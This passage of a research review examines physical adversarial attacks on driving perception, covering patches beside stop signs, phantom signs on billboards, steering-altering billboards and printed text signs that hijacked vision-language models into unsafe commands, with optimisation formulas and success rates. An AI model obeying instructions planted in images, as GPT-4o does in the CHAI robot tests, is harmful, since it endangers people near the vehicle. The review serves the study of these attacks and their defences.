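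A patch on the roof has an obvious advantage when the car moves, because it travels with the car while strips on the ground are left behind. Du and colleagues tested the ground strips only with parked cars. With the roof patch, driving raised the share of the score that remained from 25.1% to 34.3% for the grey car and hardly changed it for the white one. The comparison is imperfect because the moving cars passed through both sun and shade.

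### Use on several targets

Strips fixed around a parking space could hide every car that parks there, but each car needs its own roof sheet. None of the experiments described above tested one set of strips on a series of cars. The gap between the results for the grey car and the white one suggests that the effect would vary considerably between cars. Lee and Kolter's webcam patch could affect several objects at once, but they did not compare it with separate patches on those objects.

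Lian and colleagues designed their background attack for this use. During training, the program placed patches containing a picture of an aircraft near the real aircraft in each photograph. It then lowered the detector's scores for both the pictured and real aircraft, so that the finished pattern would hide aircraft on the patch as well as near it.

### The features that each patch disturbs

Researchers usually say that a patch on the target disturbs the object's features, while a patch beside it disturbs the object's context. Woo and Lee suggest that the ground strips interfere with cues such as road texture, shadows and the contrast between the car and its background. They did not examine the detector's internal features, so their explanation is an interpretation.

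Patches beside the target appear to lower a detector's scores in different ways from patches on it, though the best evidence is indirect. According to *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, patterns designed for positions on and outside the aircraft looked very different, even for the same detector, while two on-target methods produced patterns that differed only slightly. To find out which features are involved, researchers would need to compare the detector's feature maps with each patch in view.

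### What on-target patches now achieve

Recent attacks on pedestrians and vehicles give an idea of how well patches on the target work against newer detectors. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed a wearable patch that lowers the detector's confidence, pushes its boxes away from the person and disrupts the overlaps that non-maximum suppression relies on. On pedestrian photographs, patches designed on the detector they attacked left YOLOv9 with an mAP of 6.95% and Faster R-CNN with 28.4%, compared with 15.8% and 39.4% for a 2019 method.

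In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) placed a patch at the centre of each object in COCO photographs. Three detectors had an average mAP of 28.3% with this patch, compared with 54.2% with a plain grey patch in the same position. One of the three, SSD, was not used to design the patch, but its mAP still fell from 56.9% with the grey patch to 32.1%. The physical tests included vehicles outdoors, but the researchers show only example pictures of them.

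The two sets of figures can't be compared directly with each other or with those for the ground strips. Yan and colleagues' 6.95% is a share of what the detector finds without a patch. Zhu and colleagues give no score for photographs without a patch, so their 28.3% can only be compared with their results for plain or random patches in the same position. The distances also differ. Yan and colleagues measured the success of their printed patch, 24 centimetres square, from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, while Du and colleagues filmed from at least 40 metres.

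mAP can also exaggerate what these patches do. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, show pictures in which it drops almost to zero although the detector still finds every person. The patch had broken one accurate box into several smaller ones, or shrunk it to cover only the upper body. A car would probably still brake for such a detection.

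Cao and colleagues therefore count a pedestrian as hidden only if no predicted box touches the pedestrian's true box. By this measure, their own on-target patch succeeded in at most 52% of images on detectors it was not designed for, and at most 54% on new collections of photographs. An image counts as a success if even one person in it is hidden, so the share of pedestrians hidden may be lower. For example, if each of five people in an image had a 14% chance of being hidden, independently of the others, the attack would succeed in 53% of such images.

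## How odd do these additions look to people?

A person who sees a patterned board below a stop sign may notice the board, find it unnatural, suspect that someone put it there to fool a machine, or fail to recognise the stop sign. Papers on adversarial patches often use one word, such as "stealthy", to mean that none of these happens. But a driver can notice a garish advertisement without finding it unnatural, and can find a board unnatural without suspecting an attack. An external patch leaves the target unaltered, so people should still recognise the target, but they may notice the patch, find it unnatural or suspect an attack.

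### The designers' own judgement

Huang says that the border looked weird to people and that the signboard was more natural. These appear to be the researchers' own judgements, because the thesis summary mentions no test on people. They are reasonable, since real stop signs don't have patterned frames, while many signs have a second panel below them. But drivers expect that panel to show words or a symbol, so a board covered in colours chosen by an optimiser could look as odd as the border.

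Lin and colleagues call their trigger inconspicuous because it stays off the sign's informative surface. They also show a heat map of the areas that matter most to a detector. But people may still notice an area that matters little to a detector, and a driver checking for a stop sign looks straight at the post. Lin and colleagues' experiments on photographs, in the simulator and outdoors measured the detector's output, not people's reactions.

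Papers often call an attack natural or stealthy without testing the claim. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*. Twenty of the papers made such a claim, but 11 of those presented no experiment to support it, and only five tested it on people.

### Noticing the pattern

In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared pairs of pictures on a screen, one clean and one containing a patch. They picked out the altered picture in 94.5% of the pairs made with an existing method, but in only 4.2% of those made with a new method designed to keep the patch invisible. A printed patch cannot easily be made this hard to notice. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) points out that a camera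 must be able to pick up a physical pattern, which limits how faint it can be.

People looking for differences between two pictures probably notice more than drivers do. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes a test closer to driving, in which participants watched simulated drives with and without patterns projected onto the road to mislead a lane detector. In clear weather, about 86% missed the patterns when they were present, and 14% raised an alert even when there was no attack.

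### Finding the pattern unnatural

Li and colleagues also ran their own test with 126 people recruited from a university campus, whose average age was 22. Each person looked at 320 pictures of cars from the Carla simulator for 2.5 seconds each and rated how natural they looked from 1 to 5, while a device tracked their eyes. The full set of 2,688 pictures showed unaltered cars, cars with ordinary painted designs and cars with patterns from five published attacks.

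Unaltered cars received an average rating of 3.93, and the most natural-looking attack received 2.77. Even the unaltered cars scored about a point below the maximum, possibly because the simulated pictures looked slightly artificial. The gap of 1.16 points is therefore more informative than the attack's score alone.

Viewing conditions changed the ratings by up to 34.73%, and the cars looked more natural from farther away. This is a problem for an attacker at a junction, because Lin and colleagues' trigger worked best at close range, where people can also see it most clearly.

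The picture used to disguise a pattern also affected how natural it looked to people. Three of the attacks build their pattern around an ordinary image, such as a bird or a cartoon character. Replacing that image with a cat raised their ratings by 5% to 8%. Li and colleagues suspected that people judge whether the picture suits a vehicle, and a further survey supported this. A signboard might likewise look more natural if it carried something people expect beside a road, but the study did not include signboards.

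Ratings also depend on what people are comparing. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 online participants made 1,953 judgements of whether a picture was "natural and realistic". They accepted 80.7% of the pictures with the pattern disguised in a natural style, 77.3% of those with faint changes and 19.0% of those with an ordinary patch. All the pictures were altered, so the results do not show how often people would have accepted a clean one. When Li and colleagues applied the same disguise to cars and included clean cars in the test, it scored lower than the attack rated most natural, which scored 2.77.

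The 19.0% is probably the best guide to an undisguised external patch, since *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) notes that adversarial patches usually look like areas of noise. Patterns on the target itself have been disguised better. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), 32 people rated the realism of traffic signs on a five-point scale, and signs with simulated damage scored close to real ones. More than half of the participants had a background in computer vision, so they were not typical drivers.

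No published study appears to have shown people the same pattern both on a target and beside it, so it is unknown whether moving a pattern off a stop sign makes it less noticeable or less strange. Moving it could have the opposite effect, because people are used to seeing stickers on signs but may wonder about an unexplained coloured board.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) showed online participants an ordinary traffic cone, an adversarially shaped cone and two broken but harmless ones, each both near and far away. A similar test of signboards would need plain boards, faded panels and real advertisements, because ordinary roads contain ugly objects too. *SCOOTER* (2025) sets out a procedure for such studies, in which every participant rates both real and altered images and researchers exclude anyone who fails at least two of six attention checks.

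### Reacting to the pattern

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) describes an attack that uses a patch on the road surface to mislead a system that keeps a car in its lane. Drivers who would have left the system on in the same scene without the patch saw patches with three levels of disguise. They said whether they would take over the driving at various moments before the attack succeeded. The patches with the two stronger disguises looked as innocent to them as clean road patches.

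*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) reported a very different result. Thirty drivers sat in a parked car with a driver-assistance system and looked at a picture of a patch from an earlier physical attack. Eighty percent said they would take over driving. The researchers concluded that physical patches are not stealthy enough, but they showed drivers only one, as a comparison for their own attack on the camera's input.

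A driver who takes over control of the car doesn't necessarily suspect an attack, since they might be reacting to what looks like debris or damaged road. A board at the roadside gives drivers less reason to react than something lying in the lane, so they may not react even if they find it strange. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Recognising the stop sign

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), 121 people judged whether each picture they saw contained a real sign of a given type. An appearing attack should fool only the machine, but when one earlier attack's image included the word "STOP", 68% of people took it for a stop sign. The researchers inferred that people recognise traffic signs mainly by their text.

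An external patch leaves the text on a stop sign untouched, so this result supports the assumption that people will still recognise the sign, but it does not show how quickly. A busy pattern next to the sign might distract drivers, and measuring that would require timing people's responses.

### What a more plausible pattern costs

Designers restrict patterns to make them more plausible, but each restriction leaves the optimiser with fewer options. Dai (2026), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks in Images*, describes imperceptibility and attack success as basically contradictory aims.

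The graffiti-like stickers of Eykholt and colleagues show how a restriction works. These are the stickers from their attack on image classifiers, which Lu and colleagues later tried on detectors. The program solves

choose δ to minimise λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(x + T(M · δ)), y*) ]

Here δ is the pattern, and the mask M has the shape of the stickers. The first term limits the strength of the pattern, and NPS is the printability penalty. The last term is the classifier's loss for the wrong label y*, averaged over photographs x, where the transformation T matches the pattern to the sign's position in each photograph.

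To choose the mask's position, the program first optimises a pattern over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours changing only a few areas. Those areas are where the classifier is most vulnerable, and a patch beside the sign cannot cover them. The researchers then place the mask there and compute the pattern again. They describe the stickers as hiding "in the human psyche", because people expect graffiti and ignore it.

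In a drive-by test by Eykholt and colleagues, a poster that could alter the sign's whole surface fooled one classifier in every frame, while black and white stickers fooled it in 84.8% of frames. Stickers were also less effective than posters in their outdoor tests on detectors. The stickers cover less of the sign, so their resemblance to graffiti does not fully explain these differences.

A moderate smoothness penalty made Woo and Lee's ground strips more effective, so an attacker loses nothing by using one. But the pattern still does not look natural, because a driver would find large blotches of colour hard to explain.

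A more direct approach is to imitate a familiar object. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce images and a second to tell them from real ones, which pushes the first to produce realistic images. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* describes a GAN that produced realistic billboards to mislead a driving model. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes another that produced patches resembling common graffiti. But the paper argues that balancing a patch's content, shape, size and position for maximum effect inevitably makes it conspicuous.

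Researchers often measure the trade-off with a similarity score instead of human ratings. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, stronger simulated damage fooled the models more often but lowered the sign's structural similarity to a clean one. Li and colleagues found that this score agrees only loosely with human judgement, with a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pictures in the same order. Their own program, trained on human ratings, reached 0.75 on simulated pictures but only 0.43 on 504 real photographs. Comparing the target before and after the attack is useless for a patch placed beside it, because the target itself doesn't change.

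Huang's summary does not show how much less effective the attack became when the signboard replaced the border. The clearest measurement of how much effectiveness an external pattern loses when it is made to look plausible comes from work on hiding the attacker's intent.

### Altering one object to hide another

Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, imagine an attacker who puts an adversarial sticker on a bench so that a self-driving car misses a nearby stop sign and hits a pedestrian. The attacker claims the sticker is art, and because it is on the bench, the authorities struggle to prove that the sign was the target. Li and Shafto call this an intent-obfuscating attack and say it gives the attacker plausible deniability.

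The researchers tested whether such an attack is technically possible on COCO photographs. In each photograph, their program randomly chose two non-overlapping objects that the detector had found, then altered the pixels inside the first object's box to disrupt detection of the second. It tried to make the second object vanish, to give it a particular wrong label, or to raise the detector's overall loss, which they call an untargeted attack. They ran each attack on 4,000 sampled images per detector, with up to 200 rounds of optimisation per image.

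Besides YOLOv3, SSD and Faster R-CNN, *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* tests attacks on RetinaNet, another one-stage detector, and Cascade R-CNN, which refines its boxes over several stages. The table compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures), with YOLOv3 set to 1 for each kind of attack. The values are derived from the regression results in the paper's appendix.

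| Detector | Target vanishes | Target gets wrong label | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SSD | 0.97 | 1.43 | 3.07 |
| RetinaNet | 0.19 | 0.13 | 1.09 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.10 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.74 |

For example, if an attack made the target vanish in 20% of pictures on YOLOv3, odds of 0.10 would mean about 2% on Faster R-CNN. Li and Shafto recommend two-stage detectors as a key defence, saying they resist all three attacks better than YOLOv3 and SSD. The table supports this for the two targeted attacks, but Faster R-CNN did no better than YOLOv3 against the untargeted one.

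RetinaNet's results also weaken the idea that Faster R-CNN resists distant patches because of its second stage. RetinaNet has no second stage, yet it resisted the targeted attacks about as well as the two-stage detectors. Li and Shafto suggest that RetinaNet's training method, which concentrates on difficult examples, may be responsible.

An attacker would not choose the two objects at random. In another test, the targets were objects with a confidence below 0.5, and the altered objects were large and nearby. The targeted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on YOLOv3 and more than 70% on SSD, and the untargeted attack succeeded more than 60% of the time on the other three detectors. These conditions favour the attacker, because a large stop sign close to the camera usually has a confidence well above 0.5.

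Li and Shafto also altered arbitrary squares beside the target instead of real objects. YOLOv3 and SSD failed to detect nearly every target when the square was very close to it and had sides more than half the length of the image. Such a square covers over a quarter of the picture, far more than a roadside board normally would. After allowing for size and distance, altering a real object worked significantly less often than altering an arbitrary square for most combinations of detector and attack. An attacker who alters a real object, such as a bench, so that the change can pass as decoration therefore gives up some reliability.

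All of these tests were digital. The program had white-box access and made a new pattern for each picture, which is impractical on a road. In the main tests, it could also change the pixels to any colour, and the result did not have to look like art. Li and Shafto showed that the indirect attack can work on a detector, but they did not ask anyone whether the altered objects looked innocent.

### A driver, a road inspector and an investigator

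A passing driver has a few seconds to look and is mainly watching the traffic. An attacker only needs the driver not to react, so a board that looks odd but harmless may be enough. The studies of drivers have limits, but they are most relevant here.

A road inspector can stop and check whether anyone authorised a board. Looking natural from a moving car does little to help the board pass that check. A convincing imitation of an official panel might attract more attention than a shabby advertisement, since an inspector should know which panels belong there. The studies of physical patterns tested students, online participants and drivers, but no road inspectors.

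After a crash, an investigator may have the car's footage, the board itself and plenty of time. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* explicitly limits its claim of stealth to what drivers see, and does not claim that the equipment is hidden or the attacker unidentified. Software can also help an investigator find a pattern that people overlooked, so Dai treats imperceptibility to machines as a separate problem. In IQT's *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, a detector trained to find ten published patches in aerial images scored 0.999 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A new kind of patch might be harder to find.

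An investigator who found the pattern would still not know who made it or why. Li and Shafto argue that the law offers hardly any protection against intent-obfuscating attacks, because US computer-crime law does not explicitly address adversarial machine learning and prosecutors must prove malicious intent. However, an investigator could run the car's detector on the footage with the pattern, then again with an ordinary picture edited into its place. If only the pattern hid the stop sign, and it did so from many distances and angles, the effect was unlikely to be a coincidence. The pattern's design could therefore be evidence against the person who made it, even though placing the sticker on a bench may conceal which object it was meant to hide.

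## Can an added sign make a system see or do something else?

An attack can cause a crash by hiding a stop sign or by making a car brake for one that isn't there. In most attacks of the second kind, called appearing attacks, the detector reports the pattern itself as the object, so the attacker controls the pixels inside the false box. Huang and colleagues' patch made the detector report boats elsewhere in the image, which is harder because the attacker has to rely on how the detector uses context.

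### A sticker that YOLO v2 reported as a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues tried an appearing attack in 2018, as well as hiding attacks. To hide a sign, an attacker has to lower the score of every box on it, but a false sign needs only one box with a high enough score. Their version of YOLO v2 kept a box if its confidence multiplied by its class probability was above 0.1. The attack therefore raised one box's confidence above 0.2, then raised the probability that the box contained a stop sign. Once that probability passed 50%, the product was above 0.1 and the detector reported a sign. The formula in the paper probably contains a mistake, because it raises the class probability only while the confidence is still low, which contradicts this explanation.

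The researchers put several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet (3 metres). YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. A single sticker might fool it less often. If the detector mistook each of four stickers for a stop sign 25% of the time, independently of the others, it would report at least one stop sign in 68% of frames. Eykholt and colleagues call the results preliminary because they spent much less time optimising this attack than their hiding attacks. Success varied with the sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement, presumably because they had simulated fewer changes in conditions when designing the sticker.

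### One pattern inside another

A sticker that fools a detector only from within 3 metres is of little use on a road. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues extended the range to 25 metres with a nested pattern, which combines a long-range and a short-range design on one poster 60 cm wide.

YOLOv3 detects objects on three grids, the finest of which has 52 by 52 cells and detects small objects. The researchers aimed both designs at this grid because it relies on fewer pixels, which they expected to make it easier to fool. The whole poster looks small enough for this grid from far away, but only the central design does from nearby. If the central design is 15 cm wide, it looks as wide at 5 metres as the whole poster does at 20 metres, so the fine grid can falsely detect either one as a small stop sign.

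In simplified notation, the program updates the poster P in one of two ways:

poster looks small: P ← clip( P − ε · sign(∇L) )

poster looks large: P ← clip( P − ε · M · sign(∇L) )

Here ε is the step size, and the mask M is 1 in the centre of the poster and 0 elsewhere, so close views change only the centre. The loss is

L = (1 − C) + β · Σ_j (p_j − y_j)²

where C is the box confidence in the grid cell at the poster's centre, p_j is the predicted probability of class j, and y_j is the probability the attacker wants. The weight β balances the two terms. Reducing L makes the detector more confident that the cell contains an object and that the object is a stop sign.

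On a cloudy day, the poster fooled YOLOv3 in over 98% of frames from 5 to 10 metres, at every angle tested up to 60 degrees. From 10 to 15 metres, it succeeded in over 70% of frames at angles up to 45 degrees. From directly in front, it succeeded in over 80% of frames at distances up to 25 metres. On a sunny day, its success rate fell quickly beyond 15 metres, which the researchers attribute to reflections. The 92.4% figure in the paper's abstract comes from a hiding attack.

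The hiding patterns worked better from far away, where the detector also finds it harder to recognise a real sign. But the appearing attack worked better at close range, because the camera has to capture enough of the pattern for the detector to recognise a sign in it.

Zhao and colleagues also filmed the poster from a car that started 25 metres away. On a straight road, YOLOv3 reported a stop sign in 63% of frames at 6 km/h and 76% at 30 km/h. At a crossroads, the figures were 81% and 78%. They do not report a comparison with an ordinary poster. The lack of a comparison matters less here than it would for a hiding attack, because detectors often miss real signs but seldom report a stop sign on an arbitrary poster.

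The poster was designed on YOLOv3, but outdoors it also fooled Faster R-CNN in 48.2% of frames and Mask R-CNN, a related two-stage detector, in 56.2%. It fooled SSD in only 8.4%. A hiding pattern designed on YOLOv3 worked on Mask R-CNN in 9% of outdoor frames. The researchers suggest that Mask R-CNN is unusually sensitive to stop signs, which makes real ones hard to hide and false ones easy to create. If so, making a detector more sensitive to prevent hiding attacks could leave it more vulnerable to appearing attacks.

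### Altered logos and advertisements

An attacker can also alter something people expect to see beside a road. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered company logos so that a traffic-sign system would classify them as real traffic signs. The system looks for circles in the image, shrinks each one to 32 by 32 pixels and passes it to a classifier trained on 43 types of German traffic sign.

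The classifier gives every circle a traffic-sign label, even if the circle is a logo. The system can reject logos only because the classifier's confidence is usually low and its label changes from frame to frame. In *Rogue Signs*, a shorter account of the work (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), the classifier labelled an unaltered logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59, too low for the system to accept. It labelled the altered version a stop sign with a confidence of 1.0.

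The program looks for the alteration δ that minimises

c · average[ F(τ(x + M · δ)) ] + max( ‖δ‖, L )

F = max( highest other score − target score, −K )

Here x is the logo, M confines the changes to the logo's surface, and τ is a random change of brightness, size or perspective. F falls until the attacker's chosen label leads every other label by K, so a large K produces a confident mistake. The last term penalises visible changes, but only those stronger than L, because printing and filming would erase anything fainter. The constant c sets the balance between fooling the system and keeping the changes hard to see.

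The researchers also made custom signs from plain coloured circles. The program filled a shape such as a star, or a few words, with whatever colours worked best. It had more freedom than with a logo, which had to stay recognisable.

The researchers printed two examples of each kind on posters 30 inches (76 cm) wide and drove towards them at 16 km/h from about 25 metres away. The system gave the custom signs the attacker's label in 96.5% of the frames counted, and the logos in 52.5%. *Rogue Signs* reports 56.6% for logos, although its abstract claims over 95% for the attack as a whole. Logos may have done worse than custom signs because of the limit on visible changes. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that one of the logos had a more difficult target label. Two examples of each kind are too few to tell which explanation is right.

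These percentages count only frames in which the system found a circle. If it found the logo in 40 of 100 frames and misread it in 21 of those, the reported success rate would be 52.5%, but the system would have reported a false sign in only 21% of all frames. The circle finder also makes the attack easier, because it accepts any circular object. YOLO and Faster R-CNN are trained to detect particular kinds of object, and the researchers left attacks on such detectors to later work.

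*DARTS* also tests a sign covered with narrow lenses, which shows one picture to a driver and another to a camera at a different height. Neither picture needs an optimised pattern, but the two viewing angles must differ by at least 12.5 degrees. If the sign is at the driver's eye level and the camera is 50 cm lower, this happens only within about 2.3 metres of the sign. The researchers photographed their signs from 1.9 metres, so the test does not show that the method would work at normal road distances.

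### Phantom signs on digital billboards

The simplest way to make a system report a stop sign is to show it a picture of one. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) did this with digital billboards and projectors. They use "phantom" to mean a flat image that a driver-assistance system treats as a real object. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, and people may miss the image because it appears only briefly.

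Researchers tested a Tesla Model X, with two generations of its driving computer, and the Mobileye 630, a windscreen camera that warns the driver but does not control the car. When they inserted road signs into an advertisement on a digital billboard, the Tesla stopped in the middle of a road and the Mobileye issued false notifications. The Tesla also braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road.

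Accounts differ on how long a sign must be shown to fool each system. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, summarising an article in *Wired*, gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye. But Nassi and colleagues say on their project's web page that the Tesla stopped for a sign shown for 0.125 seconds. At 30 frames per second, 0.42 seconds is about 13 frames and 0.125 seconds is about 4. *Fooling self-driving cars by displaying virtual objects*, published by Security Affairs, presents the two figures as the time each system took to stop the car, which must be a misunderstanding because the Mobileye cannot stop a car.

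The researchers also wrote a program that finds where in an advertisement the false sign would be least noticeable. A driver looking straight at the billboard might still see the sign, but it would be gone before anyone could check.

Their proposed countermeasure, GhostBusters, uses only the camera. Four small networks examine a detected object's reflected light, surroundings, surface and apparent depth, and the system combines their outputs. A real stop sign, for example, should not have part of an advertisement around it. The researchers report that GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms in their test and rejected no real objects. Rejecting real objects is the more dangerous error, because a car that dismissed a real stop sign as a phantom would drive past it. The lack of such errors in the test does not prove that they never happen on the road.

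*bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) later tested the attack with print instead of screens. The researchers changed one number in a printed lottery advertisement and attached the advertisement to the back of a car. A Mobileye 630 PRO in the car behind read that number, and another they had not altered, as speed limits. They demonstrated this in a closed car park and did not report a success rate. The same kind of error also happens by accident, and the paper mentions a Tesla that slowed to a stop for a Burger King sign.

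The Mobileye also accepted signs in the wrong colours and a sign projected onto the leaves of a tree. The researchers conclude that the device, like many modern detectors, ignores context. These results can still fit the evidence that external patches work through context, because a detector can use an object's surroundings as evidence and still accept a clear object in an unlikely place. Zhao and colleagues found that a stop sign was harder to hide outdoors than indoors, which suggests that familiar surroundings help a detector even if it does not require them.

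### A billboard that changes the steering

Some driving models compute a steering angle directly from a camera image, without detecting objects. *DeepBillboard* (2020) presents a method for designing a printed roadside billboard that changes this angle as the car drives past. The method trains the pattern on many frames of the approach to try to make the errors both large and long-lasting, because an error in a single frame would hardly affect the car's path.

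Any change in the image can shift the steering angle a little, whereas an attack on a detector has to push a score past a threshold. The attack can therefore succeed to varying extents. A shift of one degree might be harmless, while a larger one that lasts several seconds could take the car out of its lane. These results cannot be compared directly with the percentages for false stop signs.

### Signs that a model can read

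Some experimental vehicles and robots use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. The output may be a driving command or a choice of landing site, which ordinary control software then carries out. Because the model can read text in images, an attacker can try to influence it with a written instruction.

A patch of coloured blotches works because its specific colour values disturb a network's features, and the attacker needs an optimiser to find those values. A sign with words doesn't need an optimised pattern because the model learned what the words mean in training. The model has also seen letters in many sizes, fonts and lighting conditions, so a readable sign can still work after it is printed and filmed.

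In *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking* (2024), Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues drew instructions onto images to make models abandon their original task. The attack succeeded 15.8% of the time on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images. It worked only on models that were good at both recognising characters and following instructions, abilities that also make the models useful.

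Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, applied the idea to vehicles and drones. They assume black-box access, but the attacker knows the task and the text prompt that the system gives the model. First, a language model suggests short phrases, and the program adds each one to a set of images as a plain sign. It reports the results back to the language model, which uses them to suggest better phrases. The program then searches for the best combination of wording, letter colour and, in most tasks, background colour:

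choose π to maximise Σ_i 1[ f(p, g(x_i, π)) = y_i ]

Here π is the combination, and g adds the sign to image x_i. The model f also receives the system's prompt p. The bracket equals 1 when the model gives y_i, the answer the attacker wants. The program first tries combinations from the whole range, keeps those that succeed most often, and then concentrates on similar ones.

The tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public weights. In the landing task, a drone had to choose the safer of two rooftops. In the search task, a drone looked for a particular police car, and the attacker put a false identification on another car. In the driving task, the model chose an action based on street photographs. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer on images that the program had not used to design the sign.

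| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Search | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer without any sign, so the attack's success rates on that model overstate the sign's effect. In the driving task, the sign raised the success rate by only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute the stronger results on GPT-4o to its better ability to read text.

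The wording mattered most, but colour also had a large effect in some tasks. In the landing task on GPT-4o, a sign with well-chosen words succeeded 25.5% of the time in plain colours and 72.8% of the time in optimised ones. A sign with a less suitable phrase succeeded only 6.3% of the time, even in optimised colours. In the search task, switching a well-worded sign from plain to optimised colours raised its success rate from 86.5% to 92.0%. An attacker may therefore need to test several colours, but does not need to design a pattern pixel by pixel.

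Burbano and colleagues then printed signs and tested them with a small robot car. A second robot blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o output a command to move forward 4.3% of the time. This rose to 87.8% with a sign on the second robot and 92.5% with a sign beside it. For InternVL, the rate was 17.4% without a sign, 54.3% with a sign on the second robot and 42.1% with one beside it. The margins of error for the two positions overlap for both models, so neither position was clearly better. The sign seems to work through its meaning, so it does not have to be on the obstacle.

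In one case, GPT-4o identified that moving forward could cause a collision but still gave the command to do so, citing the sign as evidence that it was safe. Unlike a detector that reports a stop sign that isn't there, the model correctly identified what was in front of it but made the wrong decision.

These tests did not include a sign with unrelated text, which would have shown whether just any added sign can confuse the models. The weak results with a poorly chosen phrase suggest that an arbitrary sign usually cannot. Newer models have since replaced the general-purpose models tested, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

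### What a person sees

A person sees an ordinary printed sign instead of a strange coloured pattern. The sign may look less suspicious from a distance, but anyone who reads it can understand the instruction and may realise it is out of place. The wording also gives an investigator clearer evidence of the attacker's intent than an abstract pattern would.

Burbano and colleagues tried to make the signs harder for bystanders to understand by writing them in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. They show examples of the driving model following signs of all three kinds, but they report no success rates for them and did not test how people reacted. Such signs would attract attention in some places and look normal in others.

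Making a vehicle ignore all written instructions would stop the attack but create another danger, because road workers sometimes direct traffic with handheld signs. Verifying who wrote an instruction would be difficult on a public road, where a vehicle may have to obey people it has never encountered. Burbano and colleagues argue that the model should instead check whether an instruction fits the situation, such as whether the road ahead is clear.

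## Do these attacks work on real roads and against complete driving systems?

A pattern that hides a stop sign from a detector in a digital image can lose its effect before it changes what a car does. Printing dulls its colours, it is filmed from an unexpected distance or angle, and sun or shade changes its appearance. Even if the detector misses the sign in some frames, the driving system may still have it stored from earlier ones.

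### The same patch, printed and digital

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, measured several of these losses separately. They printed Lee and Kolter's patch for YOLOv3 on ordinary paper and placed it in an indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They also pasted the patch into photographs of the scene. The patch was 10% to 30% as wide as the image, small enough not to cover any of the objects.

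The patch worked only near its target. The researchers pasted it at many positions and recorded YOLOv3's confidence in the tennis racket. The patch lost its effect when its edge was about 400 pixels from the edge of the racket's bounding box. Their camera recorded 720p video, which is normally 1,280 pixels wide, so 400 pixels is almost a third of the picture's width. They measured this limit only with digital patches and one object, which was unusually hard to hide. The limit also depends on the patch's size, which by default was a quarter of the picture's width. Through a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a roadside board 75 cm wide would have to be about 2.6 metres away to look that large.

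The printed patch still worked when tilted by up to 40 degrees, but it stopped working when the researchers turned it by more than 20 degrees in its own plane, like a poster hanging crooked. Larger patches hid more objects. The digital patch showed the same trends but had a stronger effect.

The researchers fixed the camera's exposure and varied the room's brightness from 4 to 61 lux. The digital patch worked at every brightness level. Dim light made little difference to the printed patch, but bright light turned parts of the image pure white, and YOLOv3 then did as well as it did without a patch. A car's camera adjusts its exposure, which should make this failure less common, though a low sun can still overexpose part of a picture.

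A patch placed on the target usually worked better in bright light. With such a patch over the picture of a person, YOLOv5's confidence was 0.63 in the dimmest light and 0.01 in the brightest. For the tennis racket, the patch worked less well as the light got brighter.

The printed and digital patches differed most under coloured light. Under one coloured lamp, YOLOv3 had an mAP of 40% with the printed patch in view. For the digital test, Schack and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the lamp's effect on a photograph taken in ordinary light, and the mAP was only 14%. The digital test therefore greatly overstated the patch's strength, but some of the gap may come from a poor imitation of the lamp, since the network learned from only 23 pictures.

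### How success changes with the camera's position

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) maps the viewpoints from which a patch works. The researchers photograph a real place from many angles and build a three-dimensional model of it, which can produce a realistic picture for any camera position. They then design a patch for one view, attach it to the object's surface in the model and move the camera without changing the patch. They call the conditions under which the attack succeeds the patch's operational envelope.

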